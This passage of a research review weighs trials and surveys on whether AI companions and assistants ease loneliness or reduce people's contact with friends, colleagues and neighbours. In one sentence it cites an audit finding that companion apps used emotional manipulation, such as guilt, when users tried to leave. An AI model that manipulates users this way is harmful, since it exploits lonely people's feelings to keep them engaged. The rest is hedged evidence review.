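An experiment can tell these effects apart only if it measures contact with people as well as loneliness. Most trials so far focus on loneliness, and none seems to have included questions about neighbours. They give indirect evidence about how AI companions affect contact with people, and almost no evidence about the effect on local ties.

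### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Talking to a chatbot seems to make people less lonely for a short while. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people recruited online to rate their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes in one of five ways. The chatbot, called Jessie, ran on a version of GPT-3 with instructions to be creative and talkative. The human partner was another participant. The table gives average loneliness on a 100-point scale.

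| How people spent the 15 minutes | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (may be chance) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell 3.7 points more among the chatbot's users than among people who used YouTube, and very slightly less than among people who talked to each other. The chatbot's advantage over doing nothing was larger, at 11.7 points, partly because sitting alone without a phone made people lonelier.

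The groups are too small to show that a chatbot is as good as a person. A rough calculation from the published test statistics gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference between them of about 7 points in the person's favour to about 6 in the chatbot's. By the same calculation, the chatbot's lead over YouTube could also be due to chance. About half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check, although De Freitas and colleagues got similar results when they included them. The people who took the chatbot for a human are an unusual group, because almost two thirds of those who met the disguised chatbot realised it was a chatbot and don't appear in the table.

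A larger trial gives firmer evidence. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,381 people talk for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 but with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant that kept to the task. It didn't fall with a chatbot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. People might report an improvement just because they were asked the same question twice, so the team asked another 713 people only after the chat. Those who had talked to the companion still scored 11 points lower on loneliness than those who had used the limited chatbot.

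De Freitas and colleagues think the companion worked mainly because people felt heard. On a 100-point scale of how heard they felt, people rated the companion 71 and the assistant 25. They also thought the companion performed better, and the trial can't fully separate the two explanations. If people seek less company because their loneliness has been relieved, someone who asks an assistant how to bleed a radiator should be affected much less than someone who tells a companion about their day. The person with the radiator might still visit a neighbour less, but because the assistant replaced the neighbour's help (help substitution).

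### When the relief wears off

De Freitas and colleagues had 314 people talk to a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while another 362 only answered questions about their loneliness once a day. The chatbot's users were about 6 points less lonely after each conversation than before it, but the relief didn't build up over the week. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, and at least as fast among the people without a chatbot.

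The comparison between the groups also favours the chatbot because its users gave their scores straight after a conversation. The 2024 draft said the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The abstract of the published version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) says it "consistently provides momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the data better.

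Brief relief from loneliness could still affect local ties. If talking to a chatbot satisfies someone's wish for company for a couple of hours, they may skip that evening's pub quiz. They could do this every week for months and end up as lonely as they began, so a trial that finds no lasting change in loneliness doesn't rule out an effect on contact.

### A fellow student or a chatbot

In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot...?* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could provide lasting relief from loneliness. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others texted Sam, a chatbot the team had designed to behave like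 an ideal friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day about what they had done.

On day 15, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely than at the start. Their loneliness had fallen by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that Sam worked like "a digital painkiller". Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing the one-sentence diary, but Sam reduced loneliness no more than the diary did.

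These results are compatible with the finding that a chatbot matches a human stranger, because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness within minutes of a single conversation, whereas Li and colleagues measured it after two weeks of daily ones. The three-way comparison was also essential, because the students who texted each other showed that loneliness can change within two weeks. With only the diary group for comparison, one might have concluded that two weeks is too short.

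De Freitas objects that it was unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li told Hepburn that it did, and that it could return to a subject, such as a barbecue, from three days before. De Freitas's second objection, that the human pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, is harder to answer. That meeting may have built some trust, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from texting a person and how much from having met them. But neighbours have usually seen each other too, so a human partner the participant has already met may be the more relevant comparison for local ties.

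Sam failed even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners did, according to the team's analysis of the conversations. But the students expressed less empathy to Sam than to each other, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. The psychologist Nicholas Epley instead suggests in Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of "being known by another person". The trial can't show which explanation is right, because a fellow student differs from a chatbot in both respects.

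A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people, and *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) mentions invitations to study groups and campus events. The chat rooms stayed open for an extra week, and 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of Sam's users. About a third of the pairs exchanged contact details. Since they attended the same university, some may have gained a local tie.

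Most of these students weren't very lonely, and a campus offers many people to meet. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC News that companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. Without a chatbot, someone who can't leave the house may watch television rather than talk to a stranger.

### Three or four weeks of conversation

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular commercial companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. By the end, 155 people remained. The two groups didn't differ in loneliness or in "social health", a scale that includes whether people feel they belong in their community and would have support from family or friends in a crisis.

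That scale comes closer than most to measuring what matters in a disaster, but the trial had only about 78 people in each group, so it would often have missed a difference of less than about 0.45 SD. Even the immediate effects of a 15-minute chat are smaller, at 0.2 to 0.3 SD.

Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a larger effect, mostly a good one, on their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52). But the experiment didn't randomly assign them to see it that way, and their scores for social health showed no such pattern. Some players also attributed humanlike qualities to the word games, and they too reported larger effects on their relationships (0.33). Part of the correlation may therefore come from people who give high ratings to everything.

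*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial of whether a friendlier AI does people more good. The researchers identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that went with behaviour meant to form a relationship, such as telling jokes or claiming to have feelings. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

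The warmer versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank as the weeks passed. At the end of the month, people with warm versions scored only 0.04 SD higher than people with cold ones on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10, so warmth can't have made much difference either way. However, this comparison was between two kinds of AI, so it couldn't show whether both had made people lonelier by the same amount.

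Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned the subject of conversation. People who discussed their feelings and personal lives ended the month in marginally worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed British politics. To check whether the personal conversations did harm, the team compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier. People who had talked about their feelings every weekday were no better or worse off than this group, while those who had talked about politics were slightly better off. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

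### How much people saw of others

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured how much people socialised with family and friends, which bears directly on the contact link. The MIT and OpenAI team had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

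On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Both changes would be expected if chatbots removed the motive to see people, but everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without AI. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes.

The random assignment produced only small differences. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely at the end than people who typed, and people who had to discuss personal subjects were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. Neither voice nor subject clearly changed how much the average person socialised. Fang and colleagues adjusted these comparisons for the time people spent chatting, which means they don't rest entirely on random assignment. The expressive voice led people to chat for longer, so the adjustment may have removed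 part of its effect.

Larger differences appeared between heavier and lighter users. Those who chatted for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjustment for how they had started. Although the trial was randomised, people chose how long to chat, so this correlation has the same weakness as one from a survey.

Displacement is an unlikely explanation because participants spent so little time chatting. The average person chatted for just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. An extra ten minutes with a chatbot can hardly replace an evening with friends, unless participants were also using other chatbots a lot outside the trial. It seems more likely that people who were seeing less of others had more time or more reason to chat.

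Among people who socialised little at the start, those assigned to discuss personal subjects socialised less at the end. Fang and colleagues made dozens of such comparisons, so this result may be due to chance, but it deserves attention because these people have the fewest contacts to lose.

### Does relief remove the wish for company?

Guingrich and Graziano found that Replika users wanted company more than people who played word games, at least for a time. This is the opposite of what we would expect if chatbots satisfied the desire for company. Participants rated how much they wanted or needed support, company or someone to talk to "right now". After one week, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was about the same after two weeks but had gone by the end of the third.

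This is ambiguous evidence against the idea that a chatbot removes the motive. The questions didn't say whose company was meant, so daily talk with a companion may have made people want to see their friends or to talk to Replika. It may also have reminded them of what they were missing. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by other researchers, who encouraged people to have emotional conversations with chatbots. Those people reported liking time with others more as the study went on.

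De Freitas cites a trial that is more encouraging for the secure-base idea. Over six weeks, college students with a companion app designed for wellness became less lonely than students without one, and felt more connected to their university. The students without the app received no intervention, so taking part in something supportive may have helped as much as the AI did. Students can also feel connected to a university without knowing the people who live on their corridor.

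In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people found the warm versions less engaging over the month, yet felt sadder when conversations ended. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future than people with cold versions did. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. People became most attached to moderately warm versions, and typical models released in 2025 were close to that level of warmth. If people keep talking to a companion that no longer cheers them up, it could take time away from other people without easing their loneliness.

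But people who intend to keep using a companion may not do so, and few participants in the other trials continued once they were free to stop. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the Replika trial, 22% of respondents from the chatbot group said they had kept using the chatbot, compared with 62% from the word-game group who said they had kept playing. Most people don't seem to form a habit of using a companion that researchers have told them to use.

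People who choose to use a companion may respond differently from trial participants. De Freitas suggests that some users could give an AI the care they would otherwise give to people, especially older users who have lost relatives or pets. Li's students showed little sign of this with Sam, but commercial apps may be better at prompting it. De Freitas cites an audit of five large companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion. Talking to such an app for two hours every night is also very different from chatting for five minutes as a paid volunteer in a study. Year-long surveys do include people who chose to use companions, but they lack the random assignment that makes these trials useful.

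## Whether companion use takes time away from people

Researchers can hardly assign people to rely on a companion for a year, so evidence about long-term use comes from surveys of people who chose to use one. The main difficulty with these surveys is reverse causation. People may turn to a chatbot because they already see less of others.

### Four surveys in a year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 people who answered at least once completed all four surveys. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions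 as well as chatting for company.

On a question about how emotionally isolated people felt, the influence seemed to run both ways. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later.

On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using them more didn't predict a fall in connection. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a sense of connection is part of people's stable self-image, so a new habit is unlikely to change it much in a few months. That may be right, but a broader scale is usually more reliable than a single question, so the lack of an effect could also mean that chatbots do little harm. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.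 The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because only the first link appears on both measures.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as a move, a breakup or the birth of a child. People didn't use chatbots more after such events, so a sudden upheaval probably doesn't explain the results, though a slower change, such as failing health, still could.

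None of this shows that people spent less time together, since someone can feel isolated in company, or see almost nobody and not feel isolated. In a randomised experiment on AI assistants, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people who gave them up for two weeks saw more of others. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with devoted users of AI companions.

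### Who uses Character.AI for company

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with their chatbots. Surveys that ask only for a main purpose therefore probably miss many companion users.

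People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, apparently by about three percentage points for each standard deviation in network size. They were also more willing to tell chatbots personal things. But they didn't use chatbots more intensively overall, and among those who shared their chat histories, network size had no clear link with how many of their conversations were about companionship.

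People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on a seven-point well-being scale than other people who used them as intensively. The gap was wider among those who confided a lot in chatbots. Confiding in friends, by contrast, usually goes with feeling better.

The chat histories suggest that some of these users were unhappy long before they started using chatbots. Of the conversations in which people disclosed a lot, 61% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. Some people described mental illness that they traced to childhood trauma, which came before their chatbot use, though a chatbot may still have made matters worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low well-being may lead people both to seek companionship from chatbots and to confide in them more.

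### The same users a year later

Much the same team surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, for *Living with AI Companions*. It is the only one of these surveys that asked how much time people spent with others in person, so it gives the most direct evidence on whether companion use reduces that time. In the second survey, people reported less in-person time with others if they used chatbots more heavily, used them more for company, or confided in them more. The table shows the difference in in-person time, in standard deviations (SD), associated with one SD more of each kind of use.

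| Kind of use | All 439 who returned | The 331 who still used chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Companionship, judged from people's own descriptions | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to confide | −0.15 | −0.11 |

These differences are small. The largest, −0.17, accounts for only about 3% of the variation in time spent with others in person, and gender predicted that time more strongly than chatbot use did. Still, if chatbots are responsible for the whole difference, their effect is close in size to the 0.2 in the invented causal chain at the start of this report.

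The study can't show that chatbot use takes time away from people. The question about in-person time appeared only in the second survey, so there is no measure of how much the same people socialised a year earlier. Although the study lasted a year, the figures in the table compare chatbot use and in-person time as people reported them on the same day.

Some users may have downloaded the app because they had taken a job working from home and missed the company of colleagues. The models adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used chatbots, but not for work.

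Both surveys measured well-being, which allows a partial check. If companion use slowly does harm, people who used chatbots heavily at the start should be worse off a year later than their initial well-being would predict. *Living with AI Companions* found no clear direct link between heavy early use and lower well-being a year later. The only association was indirect, through continued heavy use, and it was tiny (about 0.03 SD).

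The study counted chatbot use as zero for the quarter of returning participants who had given up chatbots. Some may have stopped because they had found a partner or made friends, in which case more company led to less chatbot use. When the team left out everyone who had quit, the links with companionship and confiding became weaker but didn't disappear.

Displacement is more plausible here than in the month-long trials, where the average participant chatted for only about five minutes a day. At the first survey, the average Character.AI user reported about half an hour a day, and some reported more than three hours. Half an hour is long enough to replace a conversation with a neighbor, but users could equally have taken that time from watching television.

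### The people who didn't come back

Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 743 (63%) didn't complete the second. Most of them had left Prolific, the website that recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start, had used Character.AI less intensively and were more likely to be single.

This makes some of the study's averages misleading. Agreement with the statement closest to local ties, "I feel a sense of belonging in my community", averaged 4.50 out of 7 in the first survey and 3.82 in the second. But the first average covers everyone, while the second covers only those who returned, who had lower well-being to begin with.

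Dropout could also distort the link between use and well-being. Suppose light users return for the second survey whatever their mood, while heavy users return mainly if they are unhappy and have free time. The heavy users who returned would then be unhappier than heavy users in general, and chatbots would look harmful even if they had no effect. The team estimated each person's chance of returning and adjusted for it, but this helps only to the extent that the first survey measured the factors that led people to leave.

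Dropout also affects the evidence that companion use grows. The number of people who described chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, but this count includes only the 331 people who still used chatbots and leaves out those who had stopped. People who had started out using chatbots intensively for any purpose tended to use them more for company a year later, so some people may come to use them for companionship without looking for it.

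### What users notice themselves

In May, Verasight asked 504 American adults how chatbots had affected their sense of social connection (*For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection*, 2026). A quarter had never used a chatbot. Of the rest, about 64% had noticed no change, 22% thought their sense of connection had got worse and 14% thought it had improved. In the Pew survey from February, users were almost evenly split between help and harm, though the question was about relationships rather than a sense of connection.

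These surveys cover all chatbot users, many of whom only look things up. The Elon survey, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers companion users, most of whom still prefer people. But 27% value conversations with AI as much as those with friends or family, and 20% find it more reliable or supportive at times. Thirty-nine per cent occasionally tell it things they wouldn't tell other people. Without AI, they might have told a friend some of these things, though not all. A friend who never hears that someone is ill won't know to check on them in a heat wave.

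People may also blame chatbots for a decline in conversation that began years earlier. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer found that Americans and others who wore audio recorders for research spoke about 28% fewer words a day in 2019 than in 2005. ChatGPT came out in 2022. Researchers who track chatbot users over time should therefore expect some decline in conversation even if chatbots have no effect.

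Evidence from online posts and interviews is also mixed. *Mental health impacts of AI companions* (2026) compared people's Reddit posts from before and after they started using AI companions. Their later posts dealt more with other people but also contained more language about loneliness and depression. In 18 interviews, users described both practising for real conversations and withdrawing from them.

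### Whether isolated people bear most of the risk

In September 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published "How AI companions could deepen social inequality", in which three researchers in Singapore argue that the benefits and risks fall on different people. As SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) summarises it, people with plenty of friends use a companion to practise for real conversations, while isolated people use it to replace them. The lead author, Zhang Qiyang, warns that people who most need human support may be the most exposed to harm.

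Isolated people seem more likely to turn to companions. Folk and Dunn found this by following people over time, and the Character.AI and Elon surveys found it at a single point in time. The pattern isn't universal, since single people in the Character.AI survey were slightly less likely than people with partners to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots.

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five groups by how they related to it. The most attached group was the least lonely, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point loneliness scale, compared with 4.1 in the least attached group. But the most attached group contained only about 30 people, and differences between the groups explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness. The scale also included a question about how often people lacked companionship,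 and someone devoted to a chatbot may answer "rarely" even if they go weeks without seeing anyone. A low loneliness score therefore doesn't show that a person has someone to help them in a flood.

It is much less clear that the same use does isolated people more harm. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the Character.AI data and found that companionship use was associated with lower well-being to about the same extent whether people had many confidants or few. They conclude that network size makes no meaningful difference, but the 95% confidence interval is wide enough that the gap in well-being could more than double for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller than average.

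In the study's model, one SD more intense chatbot use went with well-being 0.36 points higher for someone whose network was one SD smaller than average, and 0.14 points higher for someone whose network was one SD larger. Stanford HAI's news article *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) instead reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks. The model doesn't support the claim that intense use harms isolated people most. It also isn't good evidence that chatbots help them, because the intensity scale also measured how proud people were of using chatbots and how much they would miss them.

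The main evidence for greater harm is the trial by Fang and colleagues, but its result for people who socialised little at the start may be due to chance. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

The argument about inequality would still hold if companion use took the same fraction of a friendship from every user. People with one or two contacts would lose more of their chance of rescue than people with five, and a larger share of them would suffer that loss if they are more likely to use companions.

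These studies provide little evidence about the people for whom such a loss would be most dangerous. In Tohoku and Chicago, disasters killed older people at much higher rates. Folk and Dunn's participants were 40 on average, and half of the Character.AI users in the first survey were 27 or younger. For users that young, the effect on contact with older neighbours may matter more than the effect on their own safety, but none of these surveys included questions about neighbours.

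## When an assistant answers what a friend or colleague would have

A woman notices a damp patch spreading across her bathroom ceiling. The man upstairs retiled his own bathroom last year and could probably tell her whether it's serious, but she would have to interrupt his evening, admit that she doesn't know where her stopcock is, and owe him a favour. She can ask an AI assistant with almost no effort or embarrassment, so she sends it a photo and gets a sensible answer in seconds. The man upstairs doesn't hear about the leak, which may well be coming from his flat, and he doesn't learn that he could ask her for help in return.

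Asking an assistant instead of a friend or colleague is help substitution, and it isn't foolish. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "help-seeker's dilemma", in which people weigh the help they might get against the drawbacks of asking, above all the fear of looking incompetent. It also cites a study by Zhai and Qu in which people who sought help from AI instead of colleagues felt less indebted and more independent, which led them to ask AI more often. In the model of tie upkeep, owing fewer favours means less effort, but it also gives neighbours one less reason to visit.

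Asking an assistant about a leak can weaken a woman's tie to her upstairs neighbour only if she would otherwise have asked him. Without an assistant, she might have searched the web, called a plumber or put a bucket under the drip. Even if she would have asked him, the tie may survive because the two still chat by the bins.

### Two weeks without AI

The most direct evidence on contact is the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific for people who used it for at least 15 minutes a day and would give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 of the 625 participants to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to avoid them for one day. The second group gave up AI for a day, rather than not at all, so that its members would be less likely to drop out or guess what the researchers expected.

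A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. The team also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which showed use on any device. They could still have missed someone who used a different assistant on a phone, unless that person reported it.

Few of these people relied on AI for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if giving up AI had no effect.

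| Outcome | Difference (SD) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.01 |
| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.02 |

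These effects are small. A rise of 0.18 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile for the number of people they saw to about the 57th. Mood and general well-being didn't clearly change. The gaps in daily interactions and in time spent socialising widened over the fortnight, as one would expect if people were slowly returning to old habits.

Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it for more hours a day. Time displacement does not easily explain this, since the heaviest daily users regained the most time. Long-standing users may have come to rely on AI for more of the small questions they once asked people, though early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

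The participants' comments give only modest support to the idea that AI replaces help people would otherwise get from each other. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of comments mentioned turning to people for help or interaction that the writer would otherwise have sought from AI. If all 263 people who finished the two weeks left a comment, that is about 20 people. Some asked relatives for recipes, and others brainstormed with colleagues. More comments (18.8%) described seeking out conversation in general, while 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% reported little or no change.

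The 7.7% may be too low, because the question was about social life in general and people may not have thought a request for a recipe worth mentioning. Even so, we can't assume that the whole rise in contact came from people going back to friends and neighbours for help. Some of it may have come from people spending less time on their screens.

### Reasons to doubt the result

Participants knew which group they were in and reported nearly every outcome themselves. Someone who has agreed to give up AI for two weeks may expect to become more sociable and so pay more attention to each conversation. Participants also had to be willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out many people who depend on it for their jobs.

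By the end of the trial, 14% of the two-week group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. The two-week group had more reason to stay, because its bonus for compliance was $80 and the one-day group's was $5.71. If the one-day participants who quit were mostly busy people with plenty of friends, those who remained would be lonelier on average, which would make giving up AI look helpful. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for this and got similar estimates, but, as in the Character.AI surveys, such an adjustment can only partly correct the problem.

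The statistical evidence is also thin. The team chose its sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the effect it found on loneliness. When a sample is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant estimates (p below 0.05) tend to be inflated by chance. But the p-values for support and in-person contact stayed below 0.05 after a correction for testing several outcomes.

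The researchers had registered a plan to compare only the first and last surveys, but their main analysis also used every survey in between. They report that an analysis closer to the plan gave effects of similar size and direction. This is reassuring about the size of the effects, but less so about p-values this close to the significance threshold. About a fifth of the two-week participants who finished had used AI during the ban, so the effect of avoiding AI completely may be larger than the study found.

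The fall in loneliness was larger two weeks after the trial than during it, which is puzzling because people were free to use AI again. The two-week group said they were still using AI less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no clear difference. Two weeks may have been long enough to revive a few friendships, or people who had given up AI for that long may have wanted to believe that doing so had helped them.

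OpenAI helped to pay the participants but had no role in the study, and the result is unfavourable to its product. The larger limitation for local ties is that the trial didn't measure contact with neighbours separately. The extra people participants saw could have been colleagues, relatives from elsewhere, or neighbours. As in the social media trials, everyone around the participants also kept the technology, so a brother who gave a participant a recipe may have got it from ChatGPT.

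### Whether saved time goes to other people

When participants lost access to AI, they saw more people, and their working hours didn't measurably change. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.20 to +0.11 SD for the effect on working time, so a large increase is unlikely. These results count against the argument that AI's main effect is to free time for friends, because losing it should then have made people work longer and socialise less.

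This is fairly strong evidence against the argument for similar people over a similar period, but it doesn't disprove it. Participants may have put off difficult tasks until the fortnight was over, or done them less well in the same number of hours. The argument could also hold for some people even if it doesn't hold on average. Without AI, a carer who uses it to deal with benefit forms might well have to give up an evening out. Of the comments, 8.8% described social contact as worse or mixed during the ban.

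People may also use the time AI saves them for something other than seeing friends. Someone who finishes a report an hour early may start the next one. If so, AI would have to save much more time before it made a noticeable difference to a residents' association.

### Asking a colleague

Chow and colleagues studied requests for help directly. They recruited 248 American office workers who used AI at least a few times a week and asked them to imagine preparing part of a presentation due that day, while a colleague worked on another part. Each person read ten scenarios, eight in which they had used AI and two in which they hadn't. They then rated, on five-point scales, how much they would value, seek and use the colleague's feedback. The team removed a few hasty answers, leaving 2,444 judgements.

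People were less inclined to ask the colleague when they had used AI, by 0.24 points on average. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by improving a draft (0.26). One participant expected better ideas from AI than from coworkers. For looking up facts and for reassurance about one's own judgement, the drops were small enough to be due to chance. Whether the AI had done the task or only assisted with it made no clear difference, so even a little help may remove the reason for asking.

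The drop was smaller when colleagues could see the AI conversation in a shared workspace. People scored 0.31 points lower after using AI privately than after using it openly. The scenarios were split about evenly between the two, so by a rough calculation, scores fell about 0.4 points with private use and 0.1 with shared use, compared with working without AI. Participants said that a colleague who could see the conversation wouldn't need the background explained and would know that the person asking had already tried to solve the problem.

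Most people presumably consult AI in private at home, so the larger drop is the more relevant one for neighbours. A residents' group chat would be closer to the shared workspace if somebody posted an AI's advice about the shared boiler and somebody else said it was wrong about the valve. Chow and colleagues warn that the helper may have to read through a long shared exchange to find out what the problem is.

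The study measured intentions toward an imaginary colleague, and people under a real deadline may behave differently. The first scenario never involved AI, so some of the gap could reflect participants' enthusiasm at the start, although scores fell by only about 0.01 points from one scenario to the next. The paper's claim that junior staff's relationships are "more vulnerable" than managers' needs particular caution, because the comparison used only the scenarios with AI and included just 21 managers. Junior staff scored about half a point lower on asking for help, but they may be more reluctant to ask whether or not they use AI.

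Other studies of workers, which Chow and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. Yu and colleagues surveyed service employees in China and found that those who worked more closely with AI sought less help, apparently because they felt better able to cope alone. Tang and colleagues (2023) found that people who used AI often at work were lonelier, slept worse and drank more, but also felt a stronger need for company and helped their colleagues more.

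That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI simply makes people withdraw. Helping someone can maintain a tie just as asking for help can, and people who miss company may look for ways to be useful. But the study came out only about six months after ChatGPT's release, so it almost certainly examined earlier workplace systems that answered far fewer questions. Offering help would also do less to make up for lost contact if everyone used an assistant, because colleagues who already had an answer would have little need for it.

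Many colleagues aren't local ties. About a third of the participants in the scenario study worked remotely, and even people who share an office may live an hour apart.

### Friends who pass the question on

Students are a closer match for neighbours, because many live near each other and swap small favours to get through their courses. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 computing students at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that asking for help now often involved AI, whether or not they used it themselves.

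People sometimes asked ChatGPT before asking anyone else. One student found it comforting to struggle through an assignment with friends, but said that if ChatGPT could solve a problem, they mostly no longer asked each other. Another liked not having to be polite or judge whether the other person was in a hurry, though noticing such things is part of getting to know a friend.

In other cases, the person asked for help suggested AI or used it to answer. A student who admitted to struggling could expect to be told "just ChatGPT that instead". Another student pasted friends' questions into ChatGPT, sent back the answers, and felt that the friends' warm thanks were undeserved. One woman who had never used AI asked friends for a push in the right direction, and they sent her AI-written code.

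A person can't always avoid help substitution by choosing not to use AI. Someone who asks a neighbour how to appeal against a parking fine may be told that ChatGPT is good at that. Even if the advice is well-meant and useful, they get less of a conversation than they once would have, and they may hesitate to ask next time. Microfinance in the Indian villages similarly caused people who hadn't borrowed to lose ties, though for a different reason.

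Seventeen interviews can show that something happens, but not how often. The interviewers asked students whether AI had affected their dealings with peers, which encourages people to think of a change. The answers also suggest that students may notice change more readily in others than in themselves. One man said his peers had become less social and no longer asked each other questions, but that he had changed "only a little bit". He still compared solutions with friends, because each friend's code had a personal style, like handwriting.

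Hou and colleagues also found that some students felt isolated, and seven of the 17 spontaneously mentioned shame or stigma about using AI. Shame might send some people back to their friends, or it might lead them to hide what they had already tried, which makes it harder to ask for help with the rest of the problem.

### The emptying of Stack Overflow

Online communities keep a record of each request, so the questions people actually ask there can be counted. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is an extreme case. According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), users asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month. They asked 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 969 in September 2026.

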